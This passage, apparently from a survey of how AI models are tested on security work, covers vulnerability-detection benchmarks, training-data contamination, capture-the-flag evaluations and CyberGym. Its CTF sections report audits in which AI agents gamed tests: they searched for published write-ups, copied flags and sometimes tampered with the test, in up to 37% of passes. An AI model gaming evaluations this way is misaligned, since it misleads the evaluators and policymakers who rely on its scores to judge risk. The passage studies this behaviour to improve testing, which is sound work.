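One function in their sample signs users in to a learning website. It returns the same error for an unknown email address and a wrong password, so that an attacker can't find out who has an account. But it computes a password hash only if the address exists, and hashing takes time, so an attacker can tell the two cases apart by how long the response takes. Liu and Böhme designed a prompt, Creed, that has the model work out what the developer assumed and when that assumption would fail. With this prompt, the model found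 the flaw without seeing the rest of the program.

Creed also produced about eight reports for each known flaw it found, and many of them didn't match a known flaw. Liu and Böhme checked the first report for each of the 50 functions. Of these, 23 matched the known flaw, 14 described another vulnerability that they judged to be real, and 13 were false alarms. In ten of the 13 false alarms, the model had correctly described how the function could fail, but a caller or a called function prevented the failure. In the earlier `num_splits` example, the report "this crashes if `num_splits` is zero" is true and useful, because someone with access to the callers can check whether `num_splits` can be zero. A model that can only answer yes or no has to guess.

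Adding more code to the prompt isn't enough, according to *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026). An alternative is to let an agent look up what it needs. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) summarises an earlier comparison in which agents that could fetch a function's callers and callees got more pairs right than models given plain prompts, although the models with plain prompts often had the higher F1. That fits what Cichoń and Dmitruk found about F1 and the flag rate.

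Galea Curmi and Wilde tested four models on a real, unnamed open-source codebase, comparing a minimal prompt with a detailed prompt plus a map of which functions call which. The detailed version increased the number of security flaws found, weighted by severity, by 20–86% for the three weaker models. For GPT-5.5, the strongest, the increase was 2%, which is within the normal variation between runs. The comparison changed the prompt and the map together, so it can't separate their effects, but a strong agent may need less help working out how a program fits together.

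A low score on isolated functions therefore isn't evidence that a model can't find vulnerabilities when it can read and run a whole program. Such a model can check what the callers do with `num_splits`, or pass in a zero and see whether the program crashes. Korda and Evron's system does both. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's main study, agents working on the full codebase found 265 confirmed security flaws that weren't public at the time.

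## Public code compared with code the model has not seen

Researchers can find and delete copies of the test functions in a detector's training set. They usually can't do this for a large language model, because few developers publish their pretraining data and retraining the model would cost too much. Most vulnerability datasets draw on public records, so a model's pretraining data may already describe the flaws it is tested on.

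Researchers have tried to measure the effect of contamination by testing models on private code and on vulnerabilities published after the models' training cutoffs. In one study, the average F1 was 22 points lower on a single private system than on open-source code, but contamination is only one possible reason. Comparisons of vulnerabilities published before and after the cutoffs have given mixed results.

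### What could give the answer away

A model may have seen `tls1_process_heartbeat` in OpenSSL or in a project that copied it. The code alone reveals little, because it isn't marked as vulnerable.

A patch shows which lines changed, and the commit message may give the reason. A model that remembers the repaired code might notice, for example, that the old version has no length check. In a repair test, the patch is the answer. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that 22.0% of the patches GPT-5.6 Sol wrote as an agent closely matched the developers' own, compared with 8.3% when the model saw only the vulnerable code and its immediate context. The higher rate doesn't prove memorisation, since an agent that can read the whole repository may also pick up the project's style.

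An advisory describes the flaw and may name the file or function, but it often doesn't include the code. The advisory therefore helps a model given an isolated function only if the model recognises where the function comes from. A blog post that quotes the function and explains the flaw helps the most, because it connects the code directly to the answer. There are many such posts about Heartbleed, but there may be none about an obscure vulnerability.

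Finding a CVE number in a model's training data doesn't show that the data included the answer. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) looked for overlap between their test and datasets used to train detectors. They checked eight shared CVEs in the LineVul version of Big-Vul. For all eight, the training part contained only safe functions with the same CVE number, and the vulnerable function was only in the part held out of training. They also estimate that 84% of the overlapping samples gave a model nothing useful to memorise, but this seems to be a miscalculation, because the two problems they count affect at most 137 of the 281 samples, or 49%.

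### How much benchmark code is in the pretraining data?

StarCoder is one of the few capable code models with public pretraining data. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared the Python, Java and C/C++ files in that data with 83 software-engineering benchmarks. A program flagged possible near-duplicates, and experienced programmers then checked every flagged pair. On average, 4.8% of the samples in a Python benchmark were in the pretraining data, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++.

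The figures for vulnerability datasets were also low:

| Dataset | Samples checked | Found in pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 2,730 | 7 (0.3%) |
| D2A | 4,600 | 4 (0.1%) |
| Big-Vul and CVEfixes, for repair | 1,930 | 14 (0.7%) |
| VulnPatchPairs | 100 | 0 |
| Vul4J | 35 | 0 |
| VJBench | 15 | 0 |

If these figures are right, memorised code hardly affects StarCoder's scores on these datasets. Even if the model got all seven Devign functions right from memory, its accuracy would rise by at most 0.3 points.

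But the search probably missed a lot. It seems to have compared each benchmark sample with whole files, and it flagged a pair only if the two shared at least 70% of their combined short word sequences. A function that makes up a tenth of a file would fall far below that threshold, even if it were copied exactly. The search also covered only code, so it would have missed advisories and blog posts.

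StarCoder trained only on code with permissive licences, and Devign's two projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, mostly use stricter ones. Other models may have seen much more of this code, since a developer who collected code without regard to licences would probably have included both projects.

When the pretraining data is secret, researchers have to look for memorisation in a model's behaviour. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight code models on vulnerable functions with more and more of the variables renamed. Renaming doesn't change what the code does, but it should hurt the performance of a model that relies on remembering the exact text. On CVEfixes, performance barely changed, and the largest drop from one level of renaming to the next was below 0.1. On Devign, DiverseVul and three other datasets, the drops were typically 0.4–0.8.

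This doesn't show that the models memorised Devign but not CVEfixes. Djiré and colleagues point out that a model may also do worse after renaming because it never understood the code, and that a model may tolerate small changes to text it has seen very often. A model that gives almost every function the same verdict would also appear unaffected by renaming.

### Testing models on a closed-source system

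*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, by Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, uses 35 vulnerabilities from code that the models almost certainly hadn't seen. The code belongs to Teamscale, a commercial tool for checking code quality, with over 1.7 million lines of Java and TypeScript. Its source code isn't public, but some of the researchers work at CQSE, the company that makes it. Security experts confirmed all 35 vulnerabilities, which have since been fixed. For comparison, the paper uses 100 vulnerabilities from CWE-Bench-Java, each from a different open-source project and with its own CVE entry.

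Each model received the full text of every file that the developers' fix had changed. It had to list any vulnerabilities it found, along with the methods (Java's term for functions) that needed fixing. A model got credit for finding the known vulnerability if one of its reports included a method that the developers had changed. Any other report counted as a false alarm, even if it described a real flaw that nobody had recorded.

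In this table, the first score in each pair is for open-source code and the second is for Teamscale:

| Model | Training cutoff | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.46 → 0.22 | 0.75 → 0.40 | 0.57 → 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.74 → 0.57 | 0.51 → 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.67 → 0.45 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.71 → 0.51 |
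| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.65 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.26 | 0.51 → 0.32 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.62 → 0.36 | 0.68 → 0.46 | 0.65 → 0.40 |
| Average | | 0.56 → 0.34 | 0.67 → 0.45 | 0.59 → 0.37 |

Every score fell. Ten of the 15 drops were statistically significant at the 5% level, though none of Gemini's were.

### Why one private system can't settle the matter

The two sets of vulnerabilities differ in more than whether the code is public. Dozono and colleagues sorted both into two broad classes, access control and injection (flaws that let an attacker's input run as code or commands). All 46 open-source flaws in the access-control class are path traversals, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder by putting something like `..` in a file name. CQSE doesn't label its flaws with standard CWE types, so the 25 Teamscale flaws in this class could include other problems,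 such as missing permission checks. Missing checks are often harder to spot because the model has to work out who should be allowed to do what.

This could explain part of the result, since average F1 fell by 27 points for access control and 16 for injection. GPT-4o even did slightly better on Teamscale's injection flaws than on the open-source ones (0.67 against 0.63), although there were only ten of them.

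Teamscale is also much larger than the average CWE-Bench-Java project, which has about 280,000 lines. The models saw only the changed files, so with Teamscale they may have lacked more of the context they needed. In a different test, *HoF-Bench* (2026) found that AI systems rediscovered fewer known vulnerabilities in larger codebases.

All 35 vulnerabilities come from Teamscale, a single program with one development team and a fairly consistent style, so anything unusual about that program affects all of them. Adding more vulnerabilities from Teamscale wouldn't solve this problem, and the significance tests can't account for it because they treat the 35 as independent. Dozono and colleagues therefore call their work a case study and want to add other closed-source systems.

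A company that wants to scan its own private code should probably still give more weight to the lower scores. Models may do worse on such code simply because their training data covered its internal libraries less well, and that would matter to the company even if no model had memorised any answers.

### Why the date split was inconclusive

Dozono and colleagues also divided the open-source vulnerabilities by the year of their CVE entry, with 81 from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 or later. All five models had a lower F1 on the newer group, with drops ranging from 5 points (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini) to 26 points (o3-mini). GPT-4o found about 65 of the 81 older vulnerabilities and 11 of the 19 newer ones.

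Nineteen vulnerabilities are too few for a reliable comparison. Only three of the 15 differences were significant at the 5% level, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for making 15 comparisons.

The dividing line is also too early to test for contamination. It is the start of 2023 for every model, but the models' cutoffs range from October 2023 to October 2024. Of the 19 newer CVEs, 18 date from 2023. The pretraining data of both Claude models could have included information about all 18, and that of the other three models could probably have included information about most of them. The split therefore mostly compares older vulnerabilities with newer ones that were also public before the models' cutoffs.

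### JavaVulBench uses each model's own cutoff

Szolnoki and Antal avoid this mistake in JavaVulBench. They compare each CVE's publication date with the cutoff of the model they are testing, and call an example "clean" for that model if the CVE came out after the cutoff. Their test set has 12,139 methods from vulnerabilities published since July 2023.

| Model | Cutoff | Clean examples | F1, all examples | F1, clean only |
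|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 10,623 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 8,259 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 6,840 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 4,945 | 0.444 | 0.480 |

If memorisation were inflating the scores, the models should score lower on clean examples. Three of the four models scored higher. Szolnoki and Antal write that all four improved, but their figures show a small drop for DeepSeek-v3. They also tested four other models, for which they don't give the number of clean examples. Three of these improved and one stayed the same.

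The differences are too small to mean much. To save money, Szolnoki and Antal calculated the F1 scores from a sample of 200 methods rather than the thousands of clean examples in the table. About 80 of the 200 would be clean for Claude Sonnet 4, and perhaps 14 of those would be vulnerable. One more correct detection would then raise its F1 by about 4 points, the entire difference between its two scores. The results give no sign of a large contamination effect, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

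Zibaeirad and Vieira also found no drop in accuracy on newer vulnerabilities. They tested eight models on vulnerable and repaired code from the Linux kernel, with 628 samples from vulnerabilities up to 2024 and 206 from 2025. Average accuracy was 44.3% on the older samples and 44.7% on the newer ones. But most of the models scored close to 50%, as they would by guessing. Whatever they had read about the older flaws didn't help them, though a stronger model might make better use of it.

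### Does a fall after the cutoff show memorisation?

A model can do worse on newer vulnerabilities because they are harder or different. In Zibaeirad and Vieira's data, the older samples cover 74 types of weakness and the newer ones only 19. Access-control flaws make up 9% of the older samples and none of the newer ones. Developers may also find the easy flaws in a project first and leave the harder ones for later. Such differences could lower a model's score on newer samples even if it had memorised nothing, or hide a drop that memorisation would otherwise cause.

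Training cutoffs are uncertain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found that several developers, including DeepSeek and Qwen, state no cutoff in the sources it examined. Nemotron 3 Ultra has two cutoffs, September 2025 for its pretraining data and May 2026 for the data used in later training. Researchers sometimes disagree about a cutoff. Szolnoki and Antal give July 2024 for DeepSeek-v3, while *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) gives October 2023 for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on v3, so at least one of these dates must be wrong. The newest models have cutoffs in mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of later vulnerabilities to test them on.

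A new CVE can also describe old code, as the CVE for Heartbleed did. When a project copies a vulnerable function from a library, the copy may get its own CVE years after the library does. Splitting a dataset by CVE date would treat the copy as unseen, even though the model may have read an explanation of the same flaw in nearly the same code.

If a model's scores don't fall on material published after its training cutoff, that doesn't prove there was no contamination. Zhang and colleagues wrote two kinds of question from mathematics and physics papers with known dates. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the abstracts, most scores fell for papers published after the models' cutoffs. On multi-step problems that an AI model had written from the papers' theorems, scores rose by about 2 points on average. So a model's scores may not fall even if it has seen the source material, as long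 as the questions are worded differently enough. Most vulnerability datasets use the original code word for word, which should make memorisation easier to detect than in the rewritten problems.

There is also evidence that AI systems can do well on vulnerabilities fixed after their training cutoff. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested AI agents that sort a static analyser's real warnings from its false alarms. One agent reached an F1 of 95.5% on five C and C++ projects with fixes made 10–12 months after the model's cutoff. The flaws may have been in the code before the cutoff, but the model couldn't have learned the answers from those fixes.

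### Hiding the software's name

Another approach is to keep the vulnerabilities the same and change how easily a model can recognise them. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 20 real vulnerabilities in web applications and other software, removed product names, version numbers and other identifying details, and checked that the original attacks still worked. Six AI agents then tried to find each flaw, once with access to the source code and once without.

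The agents succeeded in 51 of 240 attempts (21%) with the names hidden and 98 of 240 (41%) with the names restored. The flaws were the same in both cases, so their age and difficulty can't explain the gap. For Copyparty, a file server, successes rose from 2 out of 12 to 12 out of 12.

Some of that improvement came from legitimate knowledge. On Copyparty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 remembered a feature of the program's interface, which a human tester could have looked up in the manual. Agents mentioned past advisories or suspected flaws in the product in only 24% of the attempts where it was named, and these memories could mislead them. On Gitea, a code-hosting program, Kimi K2.6 pursued unrelated old vulnerabilities and missed the real one. The 20-point gap therefore reflects both memorised vulnerabilities and ordinary familiarity with the software, and memorised vulnerabilities probably account for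 well under 20 points.

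## Capture-the-flag tasks with published solutions

Competitors often publish their solutions to capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, so an agent working on a task from an old competition may be able to find the complete solution. AI developers and governments have nonetheless used such tasks to judge how dangerous a model's hacking skills are.

Two results from 2026 suggest that capture-the-flag scores are too high. Agents solved 14.4% of the tasks in an old collection but only 6.3% in live competitions. An audit of 22 newer models found signs of cheating, mostly searches for published solutions, in 37.1% of successful runs. Neither result directly measures how much the scores are inflated, because the live tasks may have been harder and some models that looked for an answer could have solved the task without it.

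### Why testers reuse old competitions

CTF tasks are easy to grade. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska et al., 2024) adds that an agent has to plan several steps and act on a real system, so the tasks reveal more than a multiple-choice exam would. Competitions also provide human results for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI were using CTF tasks to assess risk before Cybench existed. Both sorted the tasks into high-school, university and professional levels, but neither released them, so nobody else could easily run the same tests. Zhang and colleagues made Cybench public partly to give policymakers better evidence. It became the first cybersecurity benchmark that Anthropic ran. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) describes later tests ranging from single CTF tasks to simulated networks. AISI's 2026 assessment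 of a stronger model also included CTF tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Writing new tasks takes expert time, and even reusing old ones is a lot of work. Shao and colleagues started with 568 tasks from CSAW, New York University's annual competition, and had checked 200 of them by hand when they published. Those 200 date from 2017 to 2023.

The solutions are public largely because people use CTFs to learn. After a competition, organisers and competitors post write-ups that explain each step and often include the flag. The organisers of the competitions that Cybench draws on published detailed write-ups, and Zhang and colleagues added a working solution to every task to prove that it can be solved. In NYU CTF Bench, the file describing each task contains its flag. The test software hides the flag from the agent, but anyone can download the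 file. These practices help other researchers check a benchmark, but they put the answers where an agent or a company collecting pretraining data can find them.

### Old tasks and live competitions

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested agents in competitions that were still running, before anyone had published solutions. Entering each agent as its own team would have distorted the rankings. If the agents had shared an account, a task solved by one would have appeared as solved to the others. The paper's software, also called CTFusion, enters the agents as a single team but keeps a separate record for each one. It passes only the first correct flag for each task to the competition.

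The study tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, which let a model run commands and use security tools. A task counted as solved if any of up to three tries succeeded, and each try was limited to about $3 of model usage. The 180 old tasks came from NYU CTF Bench. The live tasks came from five competitions in July and August 2025 and numbered 176, judging by the percentages.

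| Model | Agent program | NYU CTF Bench | Live competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Average | | 14.4% | 6.3% |

Every combination of model and agent program scored at least twice as high on the old tasks. Averaged over the two agent programs, the models ranked in the same order on both sets. The old tasks therefore seem to distort the level of the scores more than the ranking, and the level matters more for a risk assessment.

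### Contamination or harder tasks?

All three models have training cutoffs in 2024 or early 2025, after the last of the NYU tasks, so their pretraining data could have included the solutions. But harder live tasks could also have caused the gap.

Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weights that CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, gives each event. CTFtime bases these on participation, past placings and votes. The weights average 31.6 for the NYU events and 39.6 for the live ones, which Lee and colleagues call broadly comparable.

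The weights are a poor guide to how hard the tasks are for an agent, though. Among the NYU tasks, those from CSAW's qualifying round and final have almost the same average weight (31.8 and 31.4), yet agents succeeded in 6.5% of individual tries at qualifying tasks and 3.4% at final tasks. The tasks in both rounds are old and public, so contamination probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Difficulty alone can evidently halve the success rate without affecting the weights, and the gap between old and live tasks isn't much larger than that.

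One live competition, SekaiCTF, was especially hard. Five of the six combinations were unranked there, apparently because they solved nothing. Leaving out its 37 tasks would raise the live average to at most 7.8%, so this event alone doesn't explain the gap. The other four live competitions could still have been harder than CSAW.

Shao and colleagues had earlier reported a hint of contamination. Claude 3 scored 1,500 points on the 2022 final, above the human median of 1,321, but nothing in either round of 2023. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer recent tasks. GPT-4 did the opposite, scoring no points in 2022 and 300 in the 2023 qualifying round. Since one task can be worth 500 points, these totals may depend on very few tasks.

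Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate contamination from difficulty. Their live results show that these agents rarely solved new competition tasks within the $3 limit, but not how much of the 14.4% came from memory.

### A fall from 49 to 35 solves

In a more direct test, Lee and colleagues kept the tasks the same and added an instruction to the prompt: "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." They ran it with D-CIPHER and two of the models. GPT-4.1 went from 26 solved tasks to 17 and Gemini from 23 to 18, so the total fell from 49 out of 360 to 35, or from 13.6% to 9.7%. (The 360 are 180 tasks for each model, with up to three tries at each.)

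The difference of 14 solves is weak evidence of contamination. If the two sets of runs were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. A task-by-task comparison could be more conclusive, but the paper gives only totals.

The instruction is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues wanted the models to stop reusing known solutions while still applying ordinary security knowledge. A model that took "any pre-trained knowledge" literally would lose much of what it needs to solve a task honestly, and its score would fall even if the task was not in its training data. A model may also be unable to identify which ideas come from write-ups in its training data, so some contamination could survive the instruction. Even with the instruction, the two models solved a larger share of the old tasks than the 5.4% they had solved in live competitions with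 the same agent program.

The fall is therefore consistent with contamination ranging from none to substantial. This experiment doesn't establish Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success probably came from known solutions, though that conclusion may be true.

### What web search added

The evidence that agents look up solutions is much better, because lookups leave traces in an agent's log. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web-search tool, its success rate on the old tasks across the three models rose from 12.59% (68 of 540) to 24.07% (130 of 540).

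The paper reports 71 logged cases of an agent using a published solution. In 63 of these, the agent copied the flag itself. The paper doesn't report how many separate solved tasks these cases represent, but the total is close to the 62 extra solves, which suggests that lookups account for most of the increase.

This doesn't measure how often an agent would search on its own, because the prompt required every plan to begin with a web search. Lee and colleagues defend the requirement by pointing out that human competitors also start by searching for relevant techniques.

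Web search had made little difference in 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Cybench from 17.5% to 20% and lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 15%, a change of one task for each model.

### Three audits of Cybench

Three groups have since looked for cheating in Cybench logs, and their results differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (late 2025), Hamin and Edelman searched old logs from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They found four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which the model had solved a task with an online solution. These were 0.3% of all the Cybench logs, which implies a total of more than a thousand. They describe the figure as a lower bound.

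*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Meerkat study (Stein, Brown and colleagues, April 2026) found cheating by four models in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

Kouremetis and colleagues then ran their own experiment, giving 22 models 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty, with one run per task and tools for searching and reading the web. In the first of three conditions, the prompt did not mention cheating. The models passed 210 of 506 runs (41.5%), but 78 of those passes (37.1%) showed signs of cheating. Excluding those passes lowers the success rate to 26.1%.

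| Audit | Counted as cheating | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | A task solved with an online solution | All runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | A task solved with a public write-up or by tampering with the test | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | A pass in a run with any attempt to find the answer online or in the test's own files | Successful runs | 37.1% |

The rates differ partly because their denominators differ. If the models in CAISI's logs solved a fifth of their tasks, for example, CAISI's 0.3% of all runs would be 1.5% of successful runs, about half of Meerkat's rate. As a share of all runs, the 78 flagged passes are 15.4%, still about fifty times CAISI's rate.

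The definitions differ too. Hamin and Edelman counted a run only if the model had successfully used an online solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any web search that included the name of the task or competition, or words such as "writeup", as cheating. They didn't count searches for general techniques. A model that searched for a task by name, found nothing and then solved it on its own would therefore be among the 78.

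Internet access probably matters a great deal. CAISI's agents could reach the internet through their ordinary programming tools, whereas those in the 2026 experiment had tools made for searching the web. The first prompt included no rule against using these search tools to find solutions. Calling this "cheating" is therefore harsh, although the score is just as misleading.

Most of the models in CAISI's logs were also older. Newer models may be better at finding solutions, as GPT-5 was better than o3, but the evidence on how often they try is mixed. Kouremetis and colleagues saw no relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. The UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports no relationship in the institute's own tests, where every model made at least some attempts.

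GPT-5.4's measured rate of attempted cheating depends heavily on the test set-up. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the UK institute's rate for the model as 14.1%. In the experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, it tried to cheat on 57% of tasks with no instruction against it and 9% with the strictest instruction. The UK institute uses different tasks and also counts other kinds of rule-breaking, so the model has no single true rate.

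Kouremetis and colleagues work for Dreadnode, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in how people test AI systems. Their paper lists the results for each model, so readers can check the totals and draw different conclusions.

### How much did the lookups raise the scores?

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating. On that reading, GPT-5.4's score was five times what it should have been, because it passed ten tasks but only two without cheating.

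But the other two conditions show that this overstates the effect. In one, the prompt included instructions to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the flag or solution. In the other, it included a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure.

| Instruction | All passes | Clean passes | Share of passes with signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
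| Solve it legitimately | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Forbidden actions listed, with a penalty | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

(The middle row leaves out one model, Grok 4.20, whose run failed.)

Clean passes became more common when the prompt discouraged lookups. GPT-5.4 went from two clean passes to nine with the milder instruction, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight to 20. These models could evidently solve many of the tasks whose answers they had previously looked up. Counting every task with a lookup as a failure therefore underestimates their ability, although counting these tasks as successes can overestimate it.

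A better estimate of the inflation is the total pass rate without an instruction minus the clean pass rate when the prompt forbids lookups. For the 21 models in the middle row, this is 42.4% minus 36.0%, or about 6 points. For all 22 models with the strict instruction, it is about 7 points. Looked-up solutions therefore seem to have raised the average score by 6 or 7 points rather than 15, which is still a substantial error, about a fifth of the clean score.

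Individual models differed widely from the average. Grok 4.20 passed five tasks without an instruction, but only two of them cleanly, and it passed just one cleanly with the strict instruction. Most of its small score therefore came from lookups. Results for individual models are noisy because each model attempted each task only once per condition. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can move a model's total by about four tasks out of 23.

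They also point out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a Cybench score of nearly 100% without an audit of the logs. In their experiment, Opus 4.6 passed 20 of the 23 tasks without an instruction, 15 of them cleanly. With the strict instruction, it passed 17 cleanly, which suggests that much of its high score reflects real ability.

A clean pass on Cybench can still come from memory. The tasks are older than the newest models' training cutoffs, and an audit of an agent's actions may not reveal what the model remembered. If a model recalls the trick behind a task and then carries out the attack, its actions will look the same as those of a model that worked out the trick itself.

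### How was each flag obtained?

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, looked for positive evidence that an attack took place. Their system, CTF-Abacus, reads the log of a run, finds where the flag first appears, and checks whether the agent had carried out a real attack on the target by then. Two AI models judged the logs separately, and people resolved the cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning. Security researchers who reviewed a sample of 92 runs without seeing the verdicts agreed with about 94% of the "genuine" verdicts.

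The study covered six models and 240 tasks from four CTF benchmarks, including Cybench. Of the 1,056 flags recovered, 72.9% followed an attack that can be confirmed from the log. For another 10.9%, the model worked out the flag through reasoning that a person could verify. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. That share was highest on Cybench, at 31.0%.

Only 17 of the flags came from memory or an outside source. In 151 cases, the flag was exposed, so the agent could read it without performing the intended attack. This is a fault in the task or its set-up that would exist even if nobody had published a solution.

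Seventeen is 1.6% of the recovered flags, far below the 37.1% that Kouremetis and colleagues report for passes. A likely reason is that Milner and colleagues ran D-CIPHER in its default configuration, without the web-search tool that Lee and colleagues had to add. Milner and colleagues also looked for the source of the flag itself, so an unsuccessful search wouldn't count. The choice of models can't explain the gap, because Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro were tested in both the Milner and Kouremetis studies, and without an instruction, 18 of their 56 passes in the Dreadnode experiment (32%) showed signs of cheating.

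Requiring a confirmed attack lowered the models' scores by 17–23% and changed their order. The correlation between the rankings with and without this requirement was 0.60 across all four benchmarks and 0.88 on Cybench. With only six models, a few close scores can change the correlation a lot.

The lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate for every task. A flag that a model derives by sound reasoning may show the skill the task was meant to test, especially in cryptography, but it doesn't count as a confirmed attack. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on very easy tasks, even a human reviewer may be unable to tell an intended solution from a shortcut. A faulty set-up can also rule out an honest solution. In both runs they describe in detail, the agent couldn't reach its target.

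### Is looking things up part of the skill?

Real attackers can use the internet, so testing an agent without it may understate what the agent could do in practice. The AI Security Institute gives this reason for allowing internet access in one test, which it designed to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. Lee and colleagues similarly warn that removing search from competitions would hide part of an agent's ability.

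This argument is sound for some threats. Many attackers use published information about known vulnerabilities against systems whose owners haven't installed the fix. For example, dozens of explanations of the Heartbleed bug are available. An agent that found one, adapted it to a server that was still vulnerable and obtained data from the server's memory would have shown an ability that matters for security.

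CAISI's test is whether a lookup gives the agent information that wouldn't be available in the real situation the evaluation is meant to represent. If it does, the result is invalid. Agents can therefore consult general documentation and advisories about known flaws. Using a walkthrough for the exact target usually invalidates the result, because nobody publishes one for a company's private network. Looking up a competition flag does too, because a private network has no equivalent of a flag.

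Scoring also depends on what the evaluators want to learn. The Heartbleed example would not show whether the agent could have discovered the bug in 2013, when there was nothing to look up. If a CTF score is supposed to indicate how well a model finds unknown flaws, evaluators have to count a solution taken from a write-up as a failure or leave it out.

An agent that reads a write-up and then carries out the attack has at least shown that it can follow instructions and make an exploit work. Copying the flag, as agents did in 63 of the 71 lookups that Lee and colleagues found, shows only that the agent can find a string on the web. A person with no security training could do the same, so this ability adds almost nothing to what an attacker can already do.

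## CyberGym: reproducing known vulnerabilities

A capture-the-flag grader checks only a string, so an agent can score by copying it. CyberGym is harder to pass by copying, because the agent must write an input that crashes a real program, and the grader runs the program to check. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,507 such tasks, built from past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. Several AI developers, including Anthropic, report CyberGym scores when they release a model.

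Running the code prevents many of the labelling errors in older datasets, but a November 2026 audit still found mismatched materials in 22.4% of the tasks. One model's pass rate fell from 85.3% to 78.8% when the auditors counted only inputs that triggered the intended flaw. However, other mistakes in the tasks make scores too low, and the correction relies heavily on a language model's judgement.

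### From a recorded crash to a task

The tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source programs by *fuzzing*, or feeding them huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. OSS-Fuzz builds each program with a *sanitizer*, a tool that adds memory checks and stops the program with an error report if, for example, the program reads past the end of a buffer. When an input causes such a crash, the service saves the input, notifies the developers, and keeps testing new versions until the crash goes away.

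Wang and colleagues searched the last day's commits for the first one that stopped the crash. They used the code just before this commit as the vulnerable version and the code just after it as the repaired version. They took 1,368 tasks from ARVO, an existing collection of OSS-Fuzz crashes, and collected 139 newer tasks themselves.

In the main setting, the agent receives the vulnerable source code, typically about 390,000 lines, and a description of the flaw. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions by rephrasing the commit messages, and their median length is 24 words. According to one description, which names the function `ReadMNGImage`, the flaw occurs when a certain block of data in an image file is less than 5 bytes long. An agent running on GPT-4.1 looked up the function, studied a sample image to learn the format, and built a malformed image. The first version did not crash the program, but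 a slightly changed one did.

The agent can try as many inputs as it likes on the vulnerable program and see the resulting error reports, but it never sees the repaired version. The grader runs the agent's input on both versions, and the agent succeeds if the input causes a sanitizer crash only in the vulnerable one. An input that triggers Heartbleed would pass, because the repaired server rejects it instead of reading past the end of the message.

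CyberGym also has a harder setting that omits the description. GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of the tasks in that setting, compared with 9.4% when it had the description. Two easier settings add the original crash report, the patch and the repaired code.

### Why running the code avoids many labelling errors

Big-Vul labels some functions vulnerable even though the supposed fix only renamed a constant in them. Such a change can't stop a crash, so it shouldn't become the fix for a CyberGym task. Wang and colleagues reran every saved input on the versions before and after the fix before they accepted a task. In CyberGym, nobody has to decide which of several changed functions contains the flaw, and the agent isn't limited to a single function.

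Relying on sanitizers narrows the range of flaws CyberGym can test. Sanitizers mostly detect memory errors, and nearly all of the projects are in C or C++. The largest group of tasks, 458, consists of reads past the end of a heap buffer, the same kind of error as Heartbleed. CyberGym can't test for a missing permission check, because it causes no crash.

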